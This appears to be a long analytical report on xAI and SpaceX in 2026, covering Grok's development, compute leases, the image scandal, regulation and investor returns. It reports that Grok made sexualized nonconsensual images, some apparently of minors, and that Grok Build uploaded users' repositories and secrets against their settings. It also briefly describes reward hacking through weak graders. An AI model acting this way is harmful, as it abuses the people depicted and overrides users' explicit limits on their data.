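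In November, Musk was asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. This is the best recent evidence of Grok's position, and it is more believable than most of Musk's comparisons because he usually overstates what his models can do. If Grok 4.8 is at least as good as Grok 4.7, then Grok 4.7, the version customers could buy in early December, was also behind Opus 5.5.

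Grok 4.8 had no benchmark results by 6 December, according to *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026). Musk had described a limited release in mid-November, followed by one or two weeks of polishing, but that period had passed. A rumor that xAI would launch the model on 9 December was based on a faint "9" in a teaser image.

In August, Grok was close to the best models but did not lead them, and its rivals have released newer models since. That is a respectable result for a company founded in 2023, but it falls short of Musk's promise that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world by every measure.

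### Why more chips did not bring a better model sooner

xAI's computing capacity more than doubled in the first half of 2026. To see why Grok 5 did not follow, it helps to look at what a developer does with its chips.

Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and the software adjusts the parameters to make each prediction slightly better. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

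xAI has not disclosed how much text it is using for Grok 5. If it trained all 6 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, the run would take about 1.1 × 10^27 operations. At a third of its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2's first cluster would finish in about 68 days. The larger site of June 2026 would need about 17 days (both calculated). Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would shorten the run further.

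A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to explain the whole delay, which had reached eight months by December. But the estimate covers only one successful run, with the machines doing no other work. Developers also run many smaller experiments and sometimes have to restart a failed large run. xAI was training several models at once and had begun renting computing capacity to rivals.

Pretraining also has diminishing returns. A model's prediction error tends to fall by a similar proportion each time the developer multiplies the computing power by ten. So each further improvement of that size takes about ten times as much computing power as the last, unless researchers find a better method or data.

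Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This can use a lot of computing power, but it also needs good tasks and reliable grading. If a coding test accepts a broken program, more training teaches the model to write broken programs that pass. For Grok 4.5, xAI used hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering. It later trained Grok 4.7 with data from Cursor, and that data may have helped more than additional chips would have.

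xAI uses the rest of the computing power to answer users. A larger model needs more operations for every token it writes, so it is slower or more expensive to run. Musk said in October that most requests to Grok Bot, xAI's new assistant, were simple enough for an especially fast version of Grok 4.8, according to Schock. With extra chips, xAI can serve more people, but it still needs to give them a reason to choose Grok over ChatGPT.

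Newer versions of Grok have not always been larger. Musk's comparison implies that Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters, and Grok 4.7, released 14 months later, had 30% fewer (calculated).

Developers can save computing power through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models this way to develop Grok. He argued that AI companies generally do this to each other. Distillation helps a company catch up but is less useful for taking the lead, because it depends on a stronger model to copy.

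### New products for consumers and businesses

xAI kept its promise of new products more fully. It had introduced Grok Business and Grok Enterprise on 30 December 2025, a week before announcing the round. A service that lets other companies build on its image and video generator followed on 28 January, and speech tools followed in April, according to xAI's *Latest news*.

xAI had difficulty selling Grok to businesses at first. The Information's *Musk's $1.5T SpaceX IPO Target, Grok’s Slow Enterprise Push, Space Data Centers* described an "uphill battle" in December 2025, as investors were signing up for the Series E.

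Cursor improved xAI's position because many programmers already used its software. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed on an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, three times what xAI had raised in the Series E. It completed the purchase in August, paying in shares. In *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, Peers expressed mild surprise that SpaceX's AI unit was producing something of value to businesses with Grok 4.5.

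The purchase also complicated xAI's relations with OpenAI, which said in August that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, citing contract violations by Musk's companies. OpenAI lifted the restriction on 2 December.

xAI's other new products included Grok Build, a coding agent, and Grok Bot, which can sign in to websites and use apps on a person's behalf. Business Insider reported in March that a more ambitious project had stalled. This was Macrohard, Musk's attempt to simulate an entire software company with AI agents.

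In May 2026, the news site Puck's article *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* raised doubts about Grok's future as SpaceX rented out more of its computers. The three model releases between July and September suggest that Musk had not given up on AI.

### How many people use Grok, and how many pay?

SpaceX's count of monthly Grok users rose 31% in the first quarter of 2026, from 89 million to 117 million. The count includes people who used Grok inside X, some of whom may only have tapped a button under a post.

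The separate Grok app did worse after that. The data firm Apptopia estimated that its daily users had fallen 28% since April, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. The app's market share fell from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June. These figures are compatible with SpaceX's because they cover a later period and exclude people who use Grok only on X.

The decline came soon after 19 March, when xAI put Grok's image and video generator behind a paywall. The paywall may have driven away free users, but rival chatbots were also improving, and Apptopia's figures don't show why people left.

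SpaceX does not report Grok's revenue separately. The closest figure, from Sacra, is annualized revenue of $0.5 billion at the end of 2025, excluding X's advertising. That is less than $6 a year per monthly Grok user (calculated).

Grok's main subscription, SuperGrok, costs $30 a month. Even if the whole $0.5 billion had come from SuperGrok at full price, that would have meant about 1.4 million subscribers, or 1.6% of Grok's monthly users (calculated). The number of paying users could have been higher, because some people paid less through X's own subscriptions.

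The AI segment's revenue of $7.6 billion in its latest quarter is a poor measure of demand for Grok because it includes rent from other AI developers and probably some of Cursor's sales.

The US government is a prominent customer but not necessarily a lucrative one. xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military added Grok to its general AI platform in August 2026. Under a separate agreement, civilian agencies can use Grok until March 2027 for 42 cents, a price that may win users but brings in almost no revenue.

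### The founders leave

Musk founded xAI with 11 AI researchers and engineers. Several left before the Series E, and half had left by about February 2026, when SpaceX reorganized xAI into four development teams and laid off staff.

Guodong Zhang, who ran the image and video team, and Zihang Dai left in early March, while SpaceX and Tesla were auditing xAI. Ross Nordeen, the last of the 11 co-founders who had started xAI with Musk, left later that month. In April, the finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left, and Michael Nicolls, a senior executive at Starlink, became xAI's president.

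The founders' departures were a serious loss because experienced people know which experiments have failed and why, and a company cannot replace that knowledge by buying chips. The departures probably made Grok 5 harder to finish, but no source establishes that they caused the delay. xAI had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, and it released models more often after the founders left than before.

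### The image scandal

Users could reply to a photo of a real person on X with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Cases had surfaced in May 2025, but the practice became a trend in late December. Some users asked for sexual poses or for bruises and blood. Most of the targets were women and girls.

Several groups tried to measure the scale, using different methods.

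| Estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Counted public requests for 10 minutes on 2 January | 102 attempts to put women in bikinis |
| Analysis reported by Bloomberg | Measured Grok's output for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour |
| Analysis of images from 25 December to 1 January | Examined 20,000 images made by Grok | 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
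| AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit | Examined 800 recovered items from Grok's own website and app | Almost 10% showed very young-looking people in sexual activity |

The hourly figure covers only one day, but it is the best guide to the overall scale because it covers that whole day and more than one kind of request. Many of the pictures counted in the 2% figure may have been harmless, and some of the people in them may have been adults, so it is not an estimate of child abuse images. Thirty of the 20,000 images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

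The AI Forensics result is more disturbing but harder to generalize, because the 800 items researchers managed to recover may not have been typical of what people made with Grok.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gives the highest figure for children, at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, as cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). At the hourly rate that Bloomberg reported, Grok would have made about 1.1 million sexualized images in a week, of which 23,000 is 2% (calculated). The figure is therefore plausible, but courts have not examined the images one by one, and the legal definition of such material varies between countries.

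### What xAI changed

On 9 January, xAI stopped Grok's account on X from posting generated images for non-paying users. Everyone could still make them with X's "Edit image" button or on Grok's website and app, so the restriction mainly made the images less public.

A week after Wired reported the AI Forensics findings, Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The same day, xAI announced that X users would no longer be able to edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Later that month, CBS News found that the tools still allowed these edits.

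Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted faster, blocking Grok in January. They restored access within about three weeks, after X or xAI promised or added safeguards.

The problem continued after the paywall in March. Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters' finding that Grok had continued to produce sexualized images even when users said the people in them had not consented. This is hard to excuse as a failure to recognize misuse, because users had disclosed it.

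### Investigations and lawsuits

| Authority or plaintiff | Action | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Opened a case against X on 12 January | Deciding whether X broke the law |
| European Commission | Opened a case in January | Undecided in early December |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on 3 February | Musk missed a hearing on 20 April; investigation continued |
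| Irish police | Had 244 investigations by 3 March, about half over child abuse material | – |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Investigated Grok's image generation | Found in June that it had violated privacy law |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January | – |
| Three Tennessee teenagers | Sued xAI on 16 March over altered images of them | – |
| City of Baltimore | Sued xAI on 25 March under consumer protection law | – |

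The British case shows why the process is slow. Ofcom explained that if it concludes a company has broken the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update, on 14 October, when the regulator began deciding whether X had met its duties.

Ofcom also narrowed the case in October to illegal content and X's handling of complaints. It had found that some users could reach pornography without proving their age, but X then changed its systems. MLex reported in *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* that the investigation does not cover xAI because of limits in the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can therefore examine what X allowed on its network more easily than how xAI built Grok.

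In the EU, the central question is whether X had to assess Grok as one of its own risks. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the dangers their services create. X had published three annual reports under the act without assessing Grok. Vergnolle, who studied how the two companies' services fit together, argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. If the European Commission disagrees, platforms could leave an AI tool out of their risk reports even when millions of people use it through their apps.

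The EU had already fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court with the US government's support, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

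Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, also sued xAI in New York in January, saying that users had altered a photo of her as a child. The British member of parliament Jess Asato sued in June over fake sexualized images of herself. Plaintiffs in the United States have also accused xAI of training Grok on child abuse material and of leaving out standard safeguards. Courts have yet to rule on those accusations.

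### Did the scandal affect the round?

There is no evidence that it did. None of the investors xAI named is known to have commented publicly on the images.

The trend probably didn't affect the price much, because investors had signed the Series E purchase agreement on 19 December, before the trend peaked, and xAI had issued about two thirds of the stock by the end of the month. Tesla is a better test, because it agreed to invest on 16 January, two days after California opened its investigation, and still paid the full price. But Musk runs Tesla, so its decision doesn't show what an independent investor would have done.

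French prosecutors have suspected that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. They have not proved this, and SpaceX used the share price from December when it bought xAI in February.

### xAI's safety practice

xAI is unusually open about one part of how Grok works. It publishes Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, on the code-sharing site GitHub under the name SpaceXAI. Outsiders can use them to see some of the ways the company steers Grok's answers.

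These instructions can greatly affect Grok's behavior. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect", removed the instruction after the chatbot praised Hitler, and restored it about a week later. But published prompts don't show what data xAI used in training, which filters check an image before Grok posts it, or how thoroughly anyone tested them.

xAI also published a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, with Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It reported fewer factual errors than earlier versions. Many of the results came from xAI's own tests, and reporters at The Verge still had questions about safety and content filtering.

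xAI's team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, or roughly one team member for every 28 to 42 million users (calculated). The ratio is crude, since other employees may have worked on safety and X has its own moderators. But such a small team could hardly have tested every new image feature before launch.

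X's reports to the EU suggest that management also underestimated the danger. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X concentrated on keeping children off the service and gave too little attention to what adults could do with pictures of them.

xAI mostly answered press questions about the images with the same automated "Legacy Media Lies" that it had sent about the round. X gave a fuller response, saying that it removed illegal material, suspended the accounts responsible and worked with the police. It also said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That may deter some users, but it places the responsibility on them and leaves open why Grok complied.

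In July 2026, the researcher Tinh Dang found that Grok Build was uploading programmers' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage, including passwords and files that users had told it not to open. It did so even when users had switched off the setting that shares data to improve the model. xAI disabled the uploads the same day, and Musk promised to delete the data. Two days later the company published Grok Build's code, which lets outsiders check what the program sends from a user's computer, though not what xAI does with the data afterward.

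## Who uses the Memphis computers now?

Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, is now the largest outside user of the Memphis data centers. Google also rents capacity there. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month starting in December 2026, enough to match the whole Series E in less than seven months. But either company can end the agreements in the first half of 2027.

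In January, xAI had presented Colossus as Grok's "decisive compute advantage". Four months later, SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to a competitor.

### How SpaceX became a landlord

xAI had filled Colossus 1 with several kinds of chips, which made it awkward for training Grok. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) reported that xAI moved the training to Colossus 2 and left much of the older site idle. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX also had trouble with slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

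In a large training run, fast chips have to wait for slow ones. Mixing chip speeds is less of a problem when answering users, because a small group of similar chips can handle each request separately. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to answer Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic could therefore make good use of a site that was poorly suited to training Grok.

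Anthropic was also short of computers. Demand for its agents Claude Code and Cowork had taken it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

The two companies were unlikely partners. Musk had once called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). 虎嗅网 reported that xAI had trained a coding model on Claude's answers, and that its engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts after Anthropic cut xAI off. They were still doing so in mid-May, after Anthropic announced the lease.

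### What the tenants agreed to

Anthropic announced the first agreement on 6 May 2026 and soon extended it to part of Colossus 2. SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments over three years. In June, SpaceX gave the number of GPUs as about 325,000 and specified an initial three-month period before either side could give notice. The May wording that Willison (2026) quoted did not include this period.

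*Anthropic and SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that Anthropic's own filing of 26 October describes larger agreements. Anthropic had signed and amended several contracts with SpaceX between May and October.

| Tenant | Chips | Monthly payment at the full rate | Planned end | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | about November 2026 |
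| Anthropic, October terms | – | about $3.1 billion | 2029 | April 2027 for one agreement, end of May 2027 for the other |
| Google | about 110,000 GPUs | $920 million | June 2029 | about the end of March 2027 (calculated) |
| Reflection AI | – | $150 million | 2029 | – |

The October terms replace the June ones, so the two Anthropic rows should not be added together.

SpaceX signed the Google agreement on 5 June. Google would pay a reduced fee at first and the full rate from October, which comes to about $30.4 billion over the term. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, SpaceX had to deliver the 110,000 GPUs by 30 September, and Google could withdraw or take fewer until then. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also a large SpaceX shareholder.

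According to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026), Reflection AI, an American AI startup, agreed to pay SpaceX a total of $6.3 billion for computing capacity. Nvidia both backs Reflection and supplies SpaceX's chips. SpaceX had also agreed in April to supply computing capacity to Cursor, which it has since bought.

In August, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, announced another $6.7 billion of rental revenue over six months, starting in October (SpaceX, 2026, second-quarter earnings call transcript). He did not name the customer. It may have been Anthropic, because one of its amended agreements cannot be canceled before March 2027, about when the six months end.

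### How much of the $120.5 billion is firm?

The $120.5 billion in the November headlines is the most Anthropic expects to pay under its agreements, including what it has already paid. In late September the maximum was $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

Anthropic cannot cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. After those dates, either company can end each agreement with 90 days' notice. The agreements could therefore end in early April and late May 2027 at the earliest, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

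SpaceX's quarterly reports help estimate the firm part. They list an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified in October as Anthropic. Customer B provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third.

| Period | Anthropic's payments (calculated) |
|---|---|
| May and June 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $5.0 billion |
| October and November 2026 | $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion |
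| December 2026 to the earliest exits | $12.4 billion to $18.6 billion |
| **Total** | **$22 billion to $31 billion** |

For October and November, the estimate ranges from the third-quarter average to the full rate. The last period is uncertain because Anthropic did not disclose how the $3.1 billion is split between the two agreements. The estimate also assumes that SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December, as Anthropic expected.

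On these assumptions, about a fifth to a quarter of the $120.5 billion is firm. The other $89 billion to $98 billion depends on both companies choosing to continue.

SpaceX's earlier figures show a similar gap. The agreements it signed in the second quarter included $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE. Over their full terms, the Anthropic, Google and Reflection deals were worth about $81 billion at the time (calculated).

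Anthropic has a reason to stay past the spring because much of the long-term capacity it has arranged elsewhere will arrive later. But Cape Fear Advisors notes that short-term capacity costs Anthropic more, so it will have a reason to leave once it has alternatives.

### What one contract earns

Google's contract is the easiest to work through because it covers about as many GPUs as the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated that cluster's cost at $9.1 billion. SpaceX has not published the costs of serving Google, so the example rests on these assumptions:

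- Google's chips are Blackwell GPUs and cost as much to install as that first cluster. Servers and networking account for 68% of the cost, or $6.2 billion, and buildings and power equipment for $2.9 billion.
- SpaceX leases the servers for five years and pays 23% more than their price, as in its February deal with Valor's vehicle.
- The site draws 300 megawatts around the clock, and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour.
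- Staff, repairs, insurance and taxes cost 5% of the $9.1 billion each year.

| Google contract, per year | Amount (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Rent from Google | $11.0 billion |
| Lease payments on the servers | $1.5 billion |
| Electricity | $0.2 billion |
| Staff, repairs, insurance and taxes | $0.5 billion |
| **Left over** | **$8.8 billion** |

The $8.8 billion would repay the cost of the buildings in about four months. If SpaceX bought everything with cash instead of leasing the servers, it would recover its $9.1 billion in 10 or 11 months. This fits Johnsen's statement to analysts in August that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year.

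Electricity hardly affects the result, because even at twice the assumed price it would cost SpaceX only 4% of the rent. The price of the chips and how long Google keeps renting matter much more.

Anthropic's original contract worked out at about $3,850 a month per GPU, compared with $8,360 for Google (both calculated), partly because most of Anthropic's chips were older. If Google's chips are Blackwells, Google pays about 37% more for the same computing power. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, payments under Anthropic's June contract would have taken at least 17 months to cover the cost of the chips.

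### What if a tenant leaves early?

SpaceX's main risk is that its costs last longer than its tenants' commitments. It has guaranteed five years of payments on the Valor leases, while Google could leave after paying the full rate for six months. The table below shows the Google example over five years, assuming the equipment and buildings are worth nothing at the end.

| What happens | Rent (calculated) | Costs (calculated) | Result |
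|---|---|---|---|
| Google stays until June 2029, then the chips stand idle | $30.4 billion | $12.3 billion | $18.0 billion gain |
| Google leaves in March 2027, and a new tenant pays half as much | $30.4 billion | $13.8 billion | $16.5 billion gain |
| Google leaves in March 2027, and the rent SpaceX can charge halves every year | $16.0 billion | $13.8 billion | $2.2 billion gain |
| Google leaves in March 2027, and nobody else rents the chips | $5.5 billion | $10.8 billion | $5.3 billion loss |

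An early exit by Google would therefore hurt SpaceX badly only if SpaceX also struggled to find another tenant. If Google left in March, SpaceX would need about 17% of Google's rent for the rest of the five years to break even, or just under $2 an hour for each GPU (calculated).

Tenants are most likely to leave when computing capacity is plentiful, which is also when replacements would pay least. Anthropic and Google could both give notice in the same quarter, and the chips they left would by then be competing with newer ones. The examples understate this danger because they treat each exit as a separate event.

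SpaceX says it could easily replace its tenants. On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it had considered filing the Anthropic contracts with its prospectus. SpaceX replied on 1 June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because leading AI developers were short of it, or that it could use the chips itself. It added that it did not substantially depend on the business, because either side could end it in 90 days.

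That answer was reasonable in June, when rents were rising. It is harder to accept now, because one customer provides more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. If SpaceX reaches its target of $100 billion in annualized revenue in December, Anthropic's payments of $3.1 billion a month would be 37% of it (calculated).

Musk expects the shortage to continue. He told analysts that output of memory chips, the current bottleneck, was growing about 20% a year while demand was growing 200% or more. He guessed that Nvidia's next generation of chips would bring in $30 to $50 per watt. Google's contract is already within that range, at about $46 a year per watt of IT power (calculated).

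SpaceX has forecast $300 billion to $500 billion of revenue from computing once it has 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over ten years, across all its suppliers, so SpaceX would need many more tenants of Anthropic's size to meet its forecast.

### How much is left for Grok?

SpaceX does not publish how it divides its chips, so nobody outside the company can say exactly who uses the Memphis computers. The disclosed contracts give only a rough range for the end of 2026.

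The low estimate uses the chip counts in the June contracts. Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs and Google's 110,000 make up 54% of the roughly 810,000 GPUs that SpaceX had around Memphis in late November.

That is probably too low, because Anthropic's payments have since risen to two and a half times the June rate. Its chip count cannot have risen as much, because at the June price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would rent 806,000 GPUs, nearly all of them, and Google also rents chips and SpaceX trains Grok there. If the additional Anthropic chips and Reflection's chips cost as much as Google's, the tenants would together have about 674,000.

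| Late 2026 (calculated) | Tenants' share of GPUs | Tenants' share of computing power | Left for Grok and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts from June | 54% | 45% | 46–55% |
| Adjusted for Anthropic's higher payments | 83% | 80% | 17–20% |

The second row is more realistic for December, but the price of the newer chips is a guess. SpaceX may also have GPUs that Epoch AI has not counted, which would leave more for Grok.

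In August, an analyst from the bank UBS asked Musk how much capacity SpaceX would have to reserve for training Grok. Musk expected "maybe 10%", with far more going to tenants and to answering users, but gave no current figure. The 10% also excludes the chips that answer Grok's users, so it is compatible with either estimate.

### Was it a good investment, or a sign that Grok had failed?

Optimists can read the rent as proof that the build-out was worth paying for. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and Google, chose to rent SpaceX's computers, even though Google designs its own AI chips. Morningstar argued that Anthropic's contract showed that the computers were a viable business in their own right, whatever model ran on them.

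Grok's revenue alone could not have paid for the expansion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid more each month than three times the combined annualized revenue of xAI and X at the end of 2025, excluding X's advertising (calculated).

On a pessimistic reading, SpaceX had computers to spare because Grok could not use them. In its May filing, SpaceX described the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". By June it had dropped "unused" and wrote of monetizing "a portion" of its capacity. xAI also had few people left to use the chips. According to 虎嗅网, its pretraining team had fewer than five members in mid-May, down from more than 20 a year earlier.

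Morningstar made the same criticism, arguing that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX would rent Grok's training servers to. This goes a little too far, because a developer with an excellent model might still rent out an older site poorly suited to training it. But SpaceX also leased Anthropic part of Colossus 2, its newest site, where it was training Grok 5.

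SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it had enough capacity for its own models and its tenants, and that short contracts let it take chips back if it needed them. Musk described the first Anthropic deal as a 180-day lease and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic’s." That length matches the June terms of three months plus 90 days' notice. But SpaceX has since agreed to longer periods in which it cannot take the chips back.

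The Google contract suggests that SpaceX was renting out more than spare capacity. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, argues that SpaceX sold this capacity before building it, because a company with 110,000 GPUs already running would have charged the full rate at once. SpaceX might instead have been using the chips for Grok until October. Either way, it chose to offer them to Google for almost three years rather than keep them for its own models.

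Both readings are partly right. Colossus 1 became available because xAI had planned it badly for training, while the later contracts look like a deliberate new business. The rent is strong evidence that the computers were worth building at 2026 prices, but not that Grok needed them.

Renting out computers is now the larger part of SpaceX's AI business. It brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter. In the third quarter, Customer B's payments alone equaled about two thirds of the segment's $7.6 billion in revenue (calculated). Gerut reported that the segment had overtaken Starlink.

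The Next Web called SpaceX a "neocloud", a cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs, in *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Analysts became more positive about SpaceX's growth after the second quarter, according to S&P Global (2026), and management expected computing rentals to contribute the most in the near term.

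## What became of the Series E shares?

When SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, each Series E share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. A $1 million investment in the round had become SpaceX stock worth about $1.25 million (calculated) by 4 December, just under a year later. Investors could not sell on the stock market for the first six months after the merger.

### The terms of the merger

The xAI merger was a stock swap. According to SpaceX's prospectus, each Series B, C, D and E share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX Class A share. Each Series A share became the same fraction of a Class B share. Class B shares carry ten votes each.

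Series E investors received about one SpaceX share for every seven xAI shares. The merger valued SpaceX at $526.59 a share, so on paper they got $75.46 of SpaceX stock for each Series E share, exactly what they had paid.

The cash offer to xAI staff, at the same $75.46 a share, covered only common stock and Series A shares, so Series E investors had to accept SpaceX stock. Staff who chose cash were paid early and took no further risk. By 4 December, those who kept their stock held about $95 worth for each old xAI share (calculated).

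Series E investors other than Tesla owned about 7.9% of xAI before the merger and about 1.5% of SpaceX after it (both figures are calculated). At merger prices, rockets and satellites made up roughly four fifths of the combined company's value, so the value of their shares depended much less on Grok than before.

### What investors gave up

Series E investors held preferred stock in xAI and received SpaceX common stock in the merger. The most valuable right they lost was the liquidation preference, which could have returned their full $75.46 a share if xAI had been sold at a low price. If SpaceX's share price falls, the value of their holdings now falls in proportion.

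They also lost their protection against later sales of cheaper stock and their priority for dividends, though SpaceX does not expect to pay any in the foreseeable future.

For four months, former Series E investors ranked behind the holders of SpaceX's own preferred stock, who kept their preferences until the listing. Those preferences totaled $6.5 billion at the end of 2025, or about 0.5% of the combined company's value at merger prices (calculated). The ranking would have mattered only if SpaceX had lost nearly all its value.

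The exchange was reasonable for most investors. They gave up their liquidation preference, but it would have paid off only if the company did badly, and a large enough listing of xAI's own shares would have ended it anyway. In return, they received stock in a larger company that was about to list its shares. Investors who had bought Series E stock mainly for its protection had the most reason to object.

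### What $1 million became

The conversion takes four steps:

1. At $75.46 each, $1 million bought about 13,252 xAI shares.
2. At 0.1433 for one, these became about 1,899 SpaceX shares.
3. SpaceX split its stock five for one on 4 May 2026, which made about 9,495 shares.
4. At the listing price of $135, they were worth about $1.28 million.

SpaceX rounded fractions up to a whole share before the split, so the investor may have received up to five more shares.

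With that rounding, the same calculation for Tesla's $2 billion gives exactly 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, the number Tesla received. At the 4 December price, those shares were worth about $2.5 billion (calculated).

The June prospectus gave $135 only as the expected price. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed it on 11 June, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The shares closed their first day of trading at $160.95, according to Stock Analysis' *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* (2026).

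The share price had fallen to $108.10 by 5 August (Al Jazeera, *SpaceX shares slide on the heels of first quarterly report*). It recovered to $159.28 on the evening of 20 October (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Shares Rise 7.77% After Earnings, Exceed TipRanks Range*, 2026), then fell again. The latest figure is $134, up 1.51%, early on Monday 7 December (EconoTimes, *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17*, 2026). That implies the shares closed at about $132.01 on Friday.

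| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price, adjusted for the split | Value of $1 million in the Series E (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February, merger | $105.32 | $1.00 million |
| 11 June, listing price | $135.00 | $1.28 million |
| 12 June, first close | $160.95 | $1.53 million |
| 5 August, close | $108.10 | $1.03 million |
| 20 October, after hours | $159.28 | $1.51 million |
| 4 December, close | about $132.01 | $1.25 million |

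Series E investors break even at $105.32 a share. In early August, the price was less than 3% above that. By 4 December, people who bought in the listing at $135 had lost about 2%, and those who bought at the first day's close had lost 18% (both figures are calculated).

Earlier xAI investors did far better, because they had paid less for shares that converted at the same rate.

| xAI series | Price per xAI share | Equivalent price per SpaceX share (calculated) | Value on 4 December as a multiple of cost (calculated) |
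|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $1.00 | $1.40 | 95 |
| Series B | $11.97 | $16.71 | 7.9 |
| Series C | $21.65 | $30.22 | 4.4 |
| Series D | $36.56 | $51.03 | 2.6 |
| Series E | $75.46 | $105.32 | 1.25 |

The 25% gain is weak evidence about whether $75.46 was a fair price for xAI, because it reflects the performance of all of SpaceX, including Starlink. Nobody can observe what xAI's shares would be worth if the company had stayed independent.

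### When could investors sell?

Before a company lists, its existing shareholders usually sign a lock-up, promising the banks managing the listing not to sell their shares for a set period. Without one, thousands of early investors might sell at once and push the price down. SpaceX's lock-up covered every share that existed before the listing, including those that came from xAI.

SpaceX set different lock-up terms for three groups of shareholders. Musk may not sell for 366 days. Several other shareholders agreed to hold certain shares for longer than usual, with releases starting in early 2027 and ending after SpaceX reports its second-quarter results that year. Everyone else had a 180-day lock-up with early releases. The prospectus does not list the shares by xAI series, so a Series E investor could have been in either the 180-day group or the group that agreed to hold for longer.

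The dates below are for the 180-day group, counting from 11 June.

| Date in 2026 (calculated) | Released | Total free to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August, after second-quarter results | 20% | 20% |
| 20 August | 7% | 27% |
| 9 September | 7% | 34% |
| 24 September | 7% | 41% |
| 9 October | 7% | 48% |
| 22 October, after third-quarter results | 28% | 76% |
| 24 October | 7% | 83% |
| 8 December | 17% | 100% |

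SpaceX would have released another 10% in August if its shares had closed at $175.50 or more on at least five of the ten trading days up to its first results. They almost certainly did not, since Axios reported that they closed at $125.33 on 4 August, up 9.4% that day.

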